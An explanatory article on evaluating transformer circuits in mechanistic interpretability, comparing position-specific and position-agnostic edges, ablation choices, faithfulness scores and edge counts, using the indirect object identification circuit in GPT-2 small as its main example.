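# Position-specific and position-agnostic edges in the evaluation of transformer circuits

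## Circuits, edges and token positions

A circuit in a language model is a subgraph of the model's computation graph that researchers claim produces the model's behaviour on one task. The graph's nodes are the model's components, and its edges are the connections that carry one component's output into another. Searching for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

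A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, and every component runs once at each token position. A position-agnostic edge connects two components at all positions, so a circuit includes it everywhere or nowhere. A position-specific edge connects them at one particular position, so a circuit can include it there and leave it out elsewhere. The choice between them changes a circuit's measured size and test scores, and it can change which components appear necessary.

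Most of the vocabulary comes from one well-studied case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). It is still in use, and is one of the four tasks in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025).

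### Tokens, components and the residual stream

Tokens are words or fragments of words. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a library that exposes a model's internal activations, prints GPT-2's token lists for sentences almost identical to the one above. Each word is one token and the comma is another, so the example has 14 tokens, not counting a start marker that the tutorial adds. Wang and colleagues label the positions by role. "Mary", at position 2, is IO; the two occurrences of the subject "John", at positions 4 and 10, are S1 and S2; "went", at position 5, is S1+1; and the final "to", at position 14, is END.

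The model holds a vector for each position, several hundred numbers long in a small model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and its position. GPT-2 small then applies 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP block. Every component computes something from the stream and adds the result back into it. After the last layer, the model makes its prediction from the vector at END alone, converting it into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. The names are at positions 2, 4 and 10, so they can influence the prediction only if some component carries information about them to position 14.

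Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at END, the head takes the dot product of END's query with the key at every position up to and including END, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at END. The query therefore comes from the position that receives information, while the keys and values come from the positions that supply it. A connection from an earlier position to a later one is a cross-position edge. An MLP block (a small network with one hidden layer) has no such edges, because it takes the stream at one position and adds its output at the same position.

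A head or MLP block uses the same weights at every position. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero) runs 14 times on the example sentence and generally gives a different output each time.

A component in layer 9 can count as reading from layer 2, despite the six layers between them, because the residual stream is a sum. At END, the input to layer 9 equals the original encoding plus the output at END of every head and MLP block in layers 0 to 8. A head reads that sum through a linear map, so each earlier component contributes a separate term to the head's query, key or value. A normalisation step rescales the stream before each read, which makes the separation less exact than the algebra implies. Elhage and colleagues describe these connections as "virtual weights", the product of one layer's output weights and another's input weights, however far apart the layers are. For this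 reason, many circuit researchers draw edges between components in non-adjacent layers, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

### The IOI circuit as an algorithm

A model can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that together carry out a version of this procedure, with each step at a particular token position.

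| Heads | Number | Active at | Attend mainly to | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | S1+1 ("went") | S1 | Copy information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | S2 (second "John") | S1 | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | S2 | S1+1 | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | END (final "to") | S2 | Steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
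| Name mover heads | 3 | END | IO | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | END | IO | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | END | Varies | Take over when the name mover heads are missing |

The previous token heads act first, at "went", where they write information about the preceding "John". At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", while the induction heads attend to "went" and use the information written there. Both groups write a signal that the name is repeated. The S-inhibition heads carry this signal from S2 to END, where it enters the queries of the name mover heads and reduces their attention to both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object and copy it to the output. The signal contains the identity of the repeated name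 and the position of its first occurrence, and Wang and colleagues found that the position had the larger effect.

The model detects the repeat at S2 and not at END, plausibly because counting names from END is difficult. As TransformerLens' tutorial points out, a head at END that puts a weight of 0.3 on each of two copies of "John" produces much the same output as one that puts 0.6 on a single copy. Detecting the repeat at the second "John" only requires checking whether the current token has appeared earlier.

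The circuit contains no MLP blocks because Wang and colleagues did not intervene on them, although they found that the model fails at the task when they remove all the MLP blocks after the first layer. The 26 heads account for how attention moves information while most of the MLP computation continues to run.

### Ablating nodes and edges

Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing an activation during a run of the model with a value that lacks the information under study. The run uses a clean prompt, here the Mary and John sentence. Many ablations also need a corrupted prompt, which resembles the clean one but removes or changes the fact that determines the answer. One example is "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", where no name repeats and no single name is the obvious completion. Wang and colleagues generated a dataset of such three-name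 prompts, which they call the ABC distribution.

Ablation methods differ in the value they substitute for an activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset. Mean ablation substitutes the average over a reference dataset, which removes information that varies across the dataset and preserves what stays constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts built from the same template as the prompt under test, because a given position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. Resample ablation uses the same component's activation on a corrupted prompt.

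The choice among these values can change which edges belong in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, whose task is to report what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The program uses one of the model's edges only for information about token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation of that edge changes nothing and the edge does not belong in the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the positional information, so the edge does belong. Similarly, on IOI, zero ablation would include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, whereas mean ablation over sentences full of names would leave it out.

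Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a resample ablation detects only components that handle the difference between the original and corrupted prompts. If the corrupted prompt keeps both names but has Mary give the drink, the experiment traces how the model represents which name is the indirect object. Replacing every name detects a broader set of components, and they suggest doing this to confirm that a circuit is complete.

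Researchers must also decide whether to ablate a node or an edge. Suppose component A feeds both B and C, and B also feeds C. On the clean prompt, C receives e + a + b, where e is the original encoding and a and b are the outputs of A and B. Ablating node A replaces a with a replacement value a′ for every later component, so B's output changes to b′ and C receives e + a′ + b′. Ablating only the edge from A to C leaves B with the clean value, so C receives e + a′ + b. Edge ablation therefore isolates A's direct effect on C, which node ablation mixes with A's effect through B.

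*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes a still finer intervention, which duplicates the shared parts of the graph until each route from input to output has its own copy of them. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues note that this often makes the method impractical for evaluating a circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

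The usual way to test a whole circuit is to run the clean prompt, ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For IOI, the measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that raises both logits equally has no effect on it, so the measure separates which name the model favours from whether it produces a name at all. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for the full model over 100,000 prompts. A difference of 3.5 means the correct name is about 33 times as probable as the other.

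Faithfulness is the percentage of this difference that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated) ÷ (logit difference of the full model)

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 18 and "John" 14, a difference of 4. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the logits are 15 and 12, a difference of 3, so faithfulness is 75%. If the ablated logits were 16 and 11 instead, faithfulness would be 125%. If they were 13 and 14, with "John" now ahead, it would be −25%. Faithfulness can exceed 100% when the circuit omits components that work against the correct answer, such as the negative name mover heads, so a score above 100% is not a sign of an especially good circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it an unsolved problem how to judge circuits when such components are present.

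The IOI circuit's logit difference falls 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, for a faithfulness of 87%. That number depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *CircuitKIT*, a toolkit for circuit analysis, that a different ablation can even reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods. The formula varies too. Mueller and colleagues, who call circuit metrics "largely not standardized", subtract the score of an empty circuit (the model with every component ablated) from both the numerator and denominator. If the empty circuit in the example above had a logit difference of 1, the same circuit would score (3 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1), or 67%, instead of 75%.

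A faithful circuit may still leave out parts that the model uses. A circuit is complete if it and the full model continue to behave alike when the experimenter removes the same set of the circuit's nodes from both. Backup name mover heads make this a harder test. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, but it was easier to prove incomplete. The 26-head circuit was not fully complete either, since a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model.

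In a minimal circuit, every node contributes to the behaviour, and removing some set of other nodes makes that node's own contribution visible. Each of the 26 heads met this standard, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Mueller and colleagues replace the check on each node with measurements of faithfulness at many circuit sizes, which favour methods that recover the behaviour with few edges.

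### "This head matters at END" and "this head matters"

Wang and colleagues claim that head 9.9, a name mover head, matters at END. To test this, an experimenter keeps the head's output at END, which is position 14, and ablates it at the other 13 positions. To test the claim that head 9.9 matters, with no position specified, the experimenter leaves the head intact at all 14 positions. A diagram can show either claim as a single node labeled "9.9".

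A circuit can look much smaller when each token position is counted separately. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. They count pairs of a head and a token position instead, and by that count the circuit is 1.1% of the model.

Edges raise the same issue. Head 4.11 is a previous token head, which attends to the preceding token in random strings as well as in IOI sentences. In the example, the circuit relies on the head's output at "went", which induction head 5.5 reads as a key when attending from the second "John". A position-specific edge includes only that connection, while the position-agnostic edge from 4.11 to the keys of 5.5 also includes the connections at "store", "gave" and every other token in the sentence.

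Researchers who trace circuits by hand, as Wang and colleagues did, can specify the token positions involved. Automatic methods mostly have not done so. Conmy and colleagues list splitting components by token position among the choices a researcher makes before the search begins, but their algorithm, ACDC, ablates each edge at all positions together. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, object that such methods treat a head in the circuit as equally relevant at every position, although different positions often need different computations. Miller and colleagues hold that a circuit specified at particular positions should be tested at those positions. A position-agnostic circuit that includes head 9.9 includes it at all 14 token positions, and the circuit's faithfulness score cannot show at which of them the head was needed to produce the answer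 "Mary".

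## Defining and counting the edges

Researchers usually give a circuit's size as a number of edges or as a percentage of all the edges in the model. Both figures depend on the graph they drew before searching for the circuit. Conmy and colleagues point out that the graph's connections must be faithful to the model's computation, but that several graphs meet this requirement. Depending on the graph, GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges, 32,491, or more than 400,000.

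### The position-agnostic graph

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) formally defines the graph that most automatic methods search. The graph's nodes are the attention heads, the MLP blocks, an input node (the token encodings) and an output node (the logits). An edge (u, v) runs from each node u to every later node v that can read u's output from the residual stream. If the researcher separates a head's query, key and value inputs, three edges run from u to that head.

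A circuit assigns each edge a value i(u,v), which is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues run the model on a clean prompt and set the input of every node v to

input to v = Σ [ i(u,v) · z(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) · z′(u) ]

The sum runs over all edges into v, where z(u) is u's output in the current run and z′(u) is its output on the corrupted prompt. The model behaves as it would on the clean prompt if every i(u,v) is 1, and as it would on the corrupted prompt if every i(u,v) is 0. When only some edges are ablated, z(u) can differ from u's output on the clean prompt, because ablated edges earlier in the model may have changed u's input.

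The formula has no index for token position. For a prompt of T tokens, z(u) is a list of T vectors, and the same i(u,v) multiplies each one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues call this standard practice in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

### The position-specific graph

Haklay and colleagues give every node a separate copy at each token position, so head 9.9 becomes 14 nodes on the Mary and John prompt. The position-agnostic edge from head 4.11 to the keys of head 5.5 becomes 14 within-position edges, each joining the two heads' copies at the same position.

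Cross-position edges run between copies of the same head. For each head and each pair of positions t′ and t, with t′ no later than t, three edges lead to the head's output at t. They come from the value at t′, the key at t′ and the query at t. The definition includes the case where t′ equals t, because a head can attend to its own position.

The value, key and query edges have different effects when ablated. Suppose a head at the third position of a prompt gives positions 1, 2 and 3 attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Ablating the value edge from position 1 changes the vector the head copies from there but not the weights. Ablating the key edge changes the score for position 1, and the softmax then adjusts all the weights. If position 1's unnormalised weight drops from 6 to 1 while the others stay at 3 and 1, the new weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the head takes twice as much from positions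 2 and 3 as before. Ablating the query edge changes the same score, because it replaces the third position's query only where the head compares it with the key at position 1.

A simpler version of the graph omits cross-position edges. Miller and colleagues picture a separate set of edges at each position. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a language model that is not a transformer, assigns a score to each edge at each position. In a transformer, this version can specify where a head reads its inputs and where later components use its output, but not which earlier position supplied the information to which later one.

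### Tied decisions

In the position-specific graph, each within-position edge has its own value i(u,v,t). A position-agnostic circuit is the special case in which i(u,v,t) is the same for every t from 1 to T and every head keeps all its cross-position edges. Representing the circuit in this graph doesn't change its output under the same ablation, so its faithfulness score stays the same too. Most position-specific circuits have no position-agnostic equivalent.

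The smallest position-specific circuit with a given faithfulness is therefore never larger than any position-agnostic circuit with that faithfulness, provided that the edges of both are counted in the position-specific graph. A search algorithm may still fail to find this smallest circuit.

The position-agnostic graph also doesn't show how information moves between positions, because that movement happens inside its heads. The table shows how much is lost for one route through the IOI circuit, simplified to one head of each type, on the 14-token example.

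| Position-agnostic graph | Position-specific graph |
|---|---|
| Input to the value of 4.11 | The same edge, at position 4 (first "John") |
| Inside 4.11 | Value edge of 4.11 from position 4 to 5 |
| 4.11 to the key of 5.5 | The same edge, at position 5 ("went") |
| Inside 5.5 | Key edge of 5.5 from position 5 to 10 |
| 5.5 to the value of an S-inhibition head | The same edge, at position 10 (second "John") |
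| Inside the S-inhibition head | Value edge of that head from position 10 to 14 |
| S-inhibition head to the query of 9.9 | The same edge, at position 14 (END) |
| Inside 9.9 | Query edge of 9.9 at position 14, for the key at position 4 |
| 9.9 to the output | The same edge, at position 14 |

The route has five edges in the position-agnostic graph and nine in the position-specific one. Keeping the five position-agnostic edges at all 14 positions gives 70 within-position edges. The four heads add 1,260 cross-position edges, because each head has 105 pairs of positions with three edges per pair. The position-agnostic route therefore corresponds to 1,330 position-specific edges, of which the explanation uses nine.

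The two graphs also differ in what makes a circuit connected. The edges from the input to head 9.9 and from head 9.9 to the output form a complete path in the position-agnostic graph. In the position-specific graph, "Mary" at position 2 has no path to the output at position 14 unless the circuit includes a cross-position edge.

### Counting the edges in GPT-2 small

The position-agnostic total follows from the architecture. Heads in layer 0 can read only from the input node. Each layer adds 13 possible sources (12 heads and an MLP block) for the heads in later layers, so a head in layer l has 1 + 13l sources. Summed over layers 0 to 11, this gives 870. With 12 heads per layer and three inputs per head, the number of edges into heads is 870 × 12 × 3 = 31,320.

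An MLP block can also read from the 12 heads in its own layer, which run before it. It therefore has 13 + 13l sources, and the 12 blocks together have 1,014 incoming edges. The output node reads from the input node, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, for another 157. The total is

31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491

Hanna and colleagues give the same total, as does *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025).

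On a prompt of T tokens, the position-specific graph has T copies of each of these edges. It also has three cross-position edges for each of the 144 heads, or 432, for every pair of positions. There are T(T+1)/2 pairs if each position's pair with itself counts, so the total is

32,491 · T + 432 · T(T+1)/2

This formula is a reconstruction from the definitions of Haklay and colleagues, who publish totals for their datasets but no general formula. Their Greater-Than task is the best check because all its prompts have the same length. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a number above 41. GPT-2 splits each year into two tokens, so the prompt has 12 tokens. The formula gives 389,892 within-position edges and 33,696 cross-position edges, for a total of 423,588.

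The published entry is "423,59.0", evidently a misprint. The most natural reading is 423,590, two more than the formula gives. If the formula excluded each position's pair with itself, it would give 418,404, so the legible digits suggest that the published count includes those pairs.

For IOI, Haklay and colleagues report an average, because the prompts come from templates of different lengths. GPT-2 small's graph averages 593,474 edges when the indirect object is the first name in the sentence and 584,783 when it is the second. The formula gives these totals at average lengths of about 16.4 and 16.2 tokens, which are plausible for IOI prompts. This check is weaker than the one for Greater-Than because it works backwards from the totals to the lengths.

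The same reasoning applies to Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Its position-agnostic graph has 1,592,881 edges, and the position-specific formula becomes 1,592,881 · T + 3,072 · T(T+1)/2. Haklay and colleagues report averages of 25,746,710 and 25,654,744 edges for the two IOI datasets. They report averages of 33,769,271 and 32,951,978 for two datasets built from Winobias, a test of gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. The formula implies Winobias prompts of 20 to 21 tokens, and their sample prompt has 21 if each word and the full stop is one token.

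In GPT-2 small's position-specific graph, the number of cross-position edges grows with the square of the prompt length. These edges make up 8% of the graph at 12 tokens and outnumber the within-position edges beyond about 150 tokens. The position-agnostic graph has 32,491 edges for any prompt.

### Converting a circuit's size

Consider an invented position-agnostic circuit with 200 edges that touch 30 heads, tested on 12-token prompts. It contains 200 of 32,491 edges, or 0.6%. There are two ways to express its size in position-specific edges:

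| Count | Edges in the circuit | Edges in the graph | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-agnostic | 200 | 32,491 | 0.6% |
| Within-position edges only | 2,400 | 389,892 | 0.6% |
| With all cross-position edges of its heads | 9,420 | 423,588 | 2.2% |

Copying the circuit to 12 positions multiplies the edge counts of both the circuit and the graph by 12, so the percentage stays the same. The third row adds 30 × 3 × 78 = 7,020 cross-position edges, which make up three quarters of the expanded circuit. This row is the right one to compare with the circuits of Haklay and colleagues, who count cross-position edges as part of a circuit's size. A position-specific circuit of 2,000 edges is less than a quarter of the size of this expanded circuit, but a researcher who compared it with the original 200 edges would conclude that it was ten times larger.

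A position-specific edge count cannot be converted to a position-agnostic one without the list of edges. If a circuit has 1,200 within-position edges on a 12-token prompt, they could be 100 connections kept at every position or 1,200 different connections kept at one position each, so its position-agnostic size is between 100 and 1,200. Merging the positions also changes the circuit, because it restores connections that the researcher had kept at some positions and removed at others.

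Even a correct percentage can be misleading because many position-specific edges cannot affect the result. The model's answer comes from the final position, so on a 12-token prompt the 157 edges into the output node at each of the other 11 positions have no effect on it. Resample ablation makes many more edges irrelevant. In Greater-Than, the corrupted prompt first differs from the clean one at position 8, where "01" replaces the last two digits of the first year. Since heads never attend to later positions, the clean and corrupted activations at positions 1 to 7 are the same, and ablating an edge there replaces a vector with an identical one.

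Those seven positions contain 227,437 within-position edges, more than half of the graph. They also contain 1,400 of the 2,400 within-position edges in the invented circuit. A position-specific search can drop all 1,400 without reducing faithfulness, so some of the reduction in size comes from the choice of corrupted prompt and would occur even if the model used every connection identically at the remaining positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues confirmed this effect on a copying task, where attribution scores were exactly zero at all 17 positions before the clean and corrupted prompts diverged.

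### Other ways to count

Token position is only one of the choices that change the total. Pythia-160m, an open language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, but Bayat Makou and colleagues report 11,467 edges for it, about a third of GPT-2 small's 32,491. They treat a head's query, key and value as a single input, which removes 20,880 edges. The other 144 missing edges would run from heads to the MLP block in the same layer. Pythia has no such connections because its heads and MLP block run in parallel.

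Their figure for Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, is 80,581. It fits the same convention:

75,456 into heads + 4,716 into MLP blocks + 409 into the output = 80,581

When an attention head has a single input instead of separate query, key and value inputs, an edge into the head is kept or removed for all three together, just as a position-agnostic edge is kept or removed at all token positions together. Counted with single inputs, one Pythia-410m circuit has 3,444 edges, or 4.3% of the graph. With separate inputs, the graph would have 231,493 edges, and the same circuit could have up to 10,332.

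Published edge totals for GPT-2 small vary just as widely. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) lists 2,041, which fits a graph where all heads in a layer share one input. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives 10,296, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) counts 28,512 possible connections between heads. The descriptions of the first two graphs in the table below are inferred from their totals.

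| Graph of GPT-2 small | Edges | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One attention input per layer | 2,041 | *Circuit Condensation* |
| Heads and MLP blocks into heads, one input per head | 10,296 | *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* |
| Heads into heads, separate query, key and value | 28,512 | *The Communication Map of a Transformer* |
| All components, separate query, key and value | 32,491 | Hanna and colleagues |
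| The same at 12 positions, with cross-position edges | 423,588 | Formula above |

A small number of edges can therefore represent a large part of the model. *Circuit Condensation* reports an IOI circuit of 58 edges in a copy of GPT-2 small that was trained further to concentrate the behaviour in fewer connections. If all the heads in a layer share one input, an edge into that input corresponds to 36 edges in the graph of Hanna and colleagues, one for each of the three inputs of 12 heads. The 58 edges could represent up to 2,088 edges in that graph. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the manually identified IOI circuit, but the two published counts are not enough to tell which circuit is smaller.

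Edge counts also depend on the software. Miller and colleagues found that their library, AutoCircuit, and the original ACDC code count edges differently even for equivalent graphs, because AutoCircuit leaves out some edges that ACDC uses to link parts of the same component. They compared proportions of edges instead of raw numbers. This works when the circuits are otherwise defined alike, but it would not correct for cross-position edges, which raised the invented circuit's share from 0.6% to 2.2%.

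Some researchers use positions without defining a separate edge for every component. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how Gemma-2 2B learns from examples in its prompt, draws edges between positions and counts a word of several tokens as one position. A 12-position prompt therefore has at most 66 edges between different positions, however many heads the model has. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), whose nodes are learned features inside the components, treats a feature at two positions as two nodes if the prompts share a template, and otherwise uses a single node to represent the feature's effects at all positions.

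## Testing a published circuit with and without its positions

Token positions affect a circuit's faithfulness score as well as its size. Miller and colleagues measured the effect on the score by retesting circuits that other researchers had found by hand, with and without their token positions. The IOI circuit scored lower when they ignored its positions, but the Docstring circuit, which completes the documentation of Python functions, scored much lower when they kept its positions.

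### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test by six choices, in addition to the choice of metric. The experimenter decides how finely to divide the model (into layers, heads or neurons, for example), whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths, and what value to put in their place. The experimenter also decides which token positions to include, whether to remove information from a clean run or restore it to a corrupted one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. Miller and colleagues surveyed seven earlier works and found that no two used the same combination.

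| Work | What the test replaces | Token positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias (2020) | Nodes | All |
| ROME, on factual recall (2022) | Nodes | Specific |
| IOI (2022) | Nodes (paths during discovery) | Specific |
| ACDC (2023) | Edges | All |
| Docstring (2023) | Nodes | All (specific during discovery) |
| Greater-Than (2023) | Paths | All |
| Sports players (2023) | Paths | Specific |

Four of the seven final tests do not use positions. Docstring is the only case where the researchers used positions to find the circuit but not to test it. The IOI work has a different mismatch, since Wang and colleagues traced connections between heads but tested the heads as nodes.

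The direction of the test matters for positions too. An experimenter can run the clean prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and insert clean activations inside the circuit. *Prune*, the part of Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit library that runs circuits, supports both. Suppose the experimenter takes the second approach and inserts head 9.9's clean output at END. That output comes from a run in which every component worked normally at every position, so it already reflects what the duplicate token heads did at S2, even if the circuit leaves out S2. Miller and colleagues point out that restoring activations this way lets information from the clean prompt flow through edges outside the circuit. A circuit with the wrong earlier positions could therefore still score well.

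Ablating edges outside the circuit during a clean run is a stricter test. Information from the clean prompt can then reach the output only through the circuit's own edges, so a missing position can lower the score.

### What happens to the circuit's own edges

Miller and colleagues describe the test that ignores positions as "ablating at every token position, instead of only those specified by the circuit". Taken literally, this could mean ablating the circuit's own edges too, which would leave no circuit to test.

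The code rules out that reading, at least for the library. If the experimenter leaves out the prompt length in AutoCircuit's *Graph utils*, the library creates position-agnostic edges, and an edge in the circuit stays intact at every position. If the experimenter supplies the length, the library creates position-specific edges, and a circuit edge stays intact only at the positions where the circuit includes it.

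Ignoring positions enlarges the circuit. Each of the 26 IOI heads has one position in the library's version of the circuit, so the position-specific node test keeps 26 head outputs on the 14-token example. The position-agnostic test keeps each head's output at all 14 positions, or 364 in total. Miller and colleagues released the library with the paper, so the published charts very probably follow the same convention, but the code does not record the settings for each chart.

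AutoCircuit's position-specific graph is the simpler version, with no cross-position edges. If a circuit includes the edges from the duplicate token heads to an S-inhibition head at S2, that head can carry the information to any later position. A position-specific score from AutoCircuit therefore tests a weaker claim than a score on Haklay and colleagues' graph.

### The IOI circuit under eight tests

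The starting point was the published score of 87%, which Wang and colleagues got by mean-ablating nodes. They ablated every head outside the circuit, and the circuit's own heads at all positions except the specified ones.

Miller and colleagues varied three parts of this procedure. They ablated either nodes or edges, used either mean or resample ablation, and either respected or ignored the positions. They tested all eight combinations on the same published circuit. They also looked at the choice of prompts and how to average the results.

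| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ignore positions instead of respecting them | Lower |
| Average replacement values over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of the logit differences | Substantially higher |
| Put the repeated name first in the sentence | Higher |

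Ablating edges at the specified positions comes closest to testing the published hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues described connections between heads at particular positions. This gave a median score close to 150%. With only its own edges intact, the circuit favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model does, which Miller and colleagues call concerning. A score of 150% is also a worse match to the full model's 100% than 87% is.

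The difference between 87% and 150% is not due only to replacing nodes with edges. The original 87% is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's average, whereas the figure of about 150% is the median of percentages calculated separately for each prompt. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, for a score of 89%. The separate percentages are 75% and 200%, with an average of 138%. Miller and colleagues also computed the replacement averages from a different set of ABC prompts, and the size of that set affects the score. Their comparison of edges with nodes is more reliable because both tests came from the same experiment.

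Node ablation leaves many more connections in place than edge ablation does, because it cannot remove a connection between two heads that both belong to the circuit. For example, the node test keeps the connection between a previous token head and the name mover heads, although Wang and colleagues did not include it in their circuit. The 87% score is therefore for a larger circuit than the one in the published diagram.

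Ignoring positions also keeps more connections, and it consistently lowered the score. The circuit definition in AutoCircuit's *Ioi official* offers a likely reason for part of the drop in the edge test. In the position-specific version, the name mover heads can read the original tokens only at IO, the position of "Mary". They receive replacement values at both occurrences of "John", so they have little chance to copy "John" to the output. In the position-agnostic version, the same input edge is intact at every position. A name mover head that puts some attention on "John" can then copy that name too, which raises the logit for "John" and reduces the logit difference. The full model can also do this, which would help to explain why the position-specific circuit scores above 100%.

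Miller and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it cannot fully account for the drop in score. In the node test, the name mover heads can read both names whether or not the test is position-specific, yet the score still falls when the test is position-agnostic. Something else at the additional positions must also push the model away from the right answer.

When the code adds MLP blocks between the final heads and the output, it uses the index of the END position as an upper limit on the layer number. On an IOI prompt, that index is larger than 11, GPT-2 small's last layer, so the code adds every MLP block after the heads. If the experimenter requests the position-agnostic circuit without supplying any word positions, the index defaults to 0 and the code adds none of these blocks. The two circuits would then differ in their connections as well as their positions. It is unclear whether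 this affected the published results, but anyone repeating the comparison should check that both circuits contain the same connections before the positions are applied.

According to its documentation, the library bases the positions on its developer's interpretation of the original paper. It also offers a version of the circuit that drops every MLP block except the first, because most of the edges to and from the other blocks probably do not matter.

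### The spread between prompts

Scores varied widely between prompts, which a single average does not show. In the node test with mean ablation and specified positions, the middle half of the prompts' scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores can arise when the full model's logit difference between the names is small. If it is 0.01 on a prompt and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%.

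The extreme values are partly due to a flaw in the metric, but the wide middle range is harder to explain that way. The circuit overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others, so the errors partly cancel in the average. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should also have low variance across prompts, and recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases directly. They compared the full output distributions of circuit and model using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, so no division by a small logit difference was involved. Under resample ablation, the IOI and Docstring circuits still failed to behave like the full model on some ordinary prompts from their own tasks. The variation between prompts is therefore not just a product of the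 percentage formula.

If ignoring positions changes the average by 10 points while individual prompts vary by 50, the experimenter needs to compare the two tests prompt by prompt. The average alone cannot show whether the additional positions have a small effect on every prompt or large effects in opposite directions on different prompts.

### Why keeping more edges can lower the score

A larger circuit does not necessarily recover more of the model's behaviour, because many edges do not push toward the right answer.

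Suppose a model's contributions to the logit difference add up, and ablation sets a contribution to zero. One edge adds 3 at END and −1 at an earlier position. A second edge, outside both circuits compared here, adds 2. The full model's logit difference is 3 − 1 + 2 = 4. A position-specific circuit that includes the first edge only at END recovers 3 of the 4, or 75%. The position-agnostic circuit must include that edge at both positions, so it recovers 2 of the 4, or 50%.

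If the earlier contribution is +1 instead of −1, the result reverses:

| Earlier contribution | Full model | Position-specific circuit | Position-agnostic circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 3 (75%) | 2 (50%) |
| +1 | 6 | 3 (50%) | 4 (67%) |

More generally, let a be what the circuit's edges contribute at the specified positions, b what the same edges contribute at all other positions, and c what everything outside the circuit contributes. The scores are

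position-specific: a ÷ (a + b + c)

position-agnostic: (a + b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Ignoring positions changes the score by b ÷ (a + b + c). If the full model favours the right answer, the score rises when b is positive and falls when b is negative. In this simple model, the fall in the IOI score means that the circuit's components, on balance, reduce the preference for the right answer at the positions that Wang and colleagues left out.

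A lower score can also be a better one. Suppose a is 6, b is −1 and c is −1, so that the full model's logit difference is again 4. The position-specific circuit scores 150% and the position-agnostic one scores 125%. The larger, position-agnostic circuit is closer to the full model's behaviour because its score is closer to 100%. A researcher who ranked circuits by the highest score would choose the less faithful one. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* similarly points out that the definitions of faithfulness, completeness and minimality seem reasonable in plain language, but their formulas can produce counterintuitive results.

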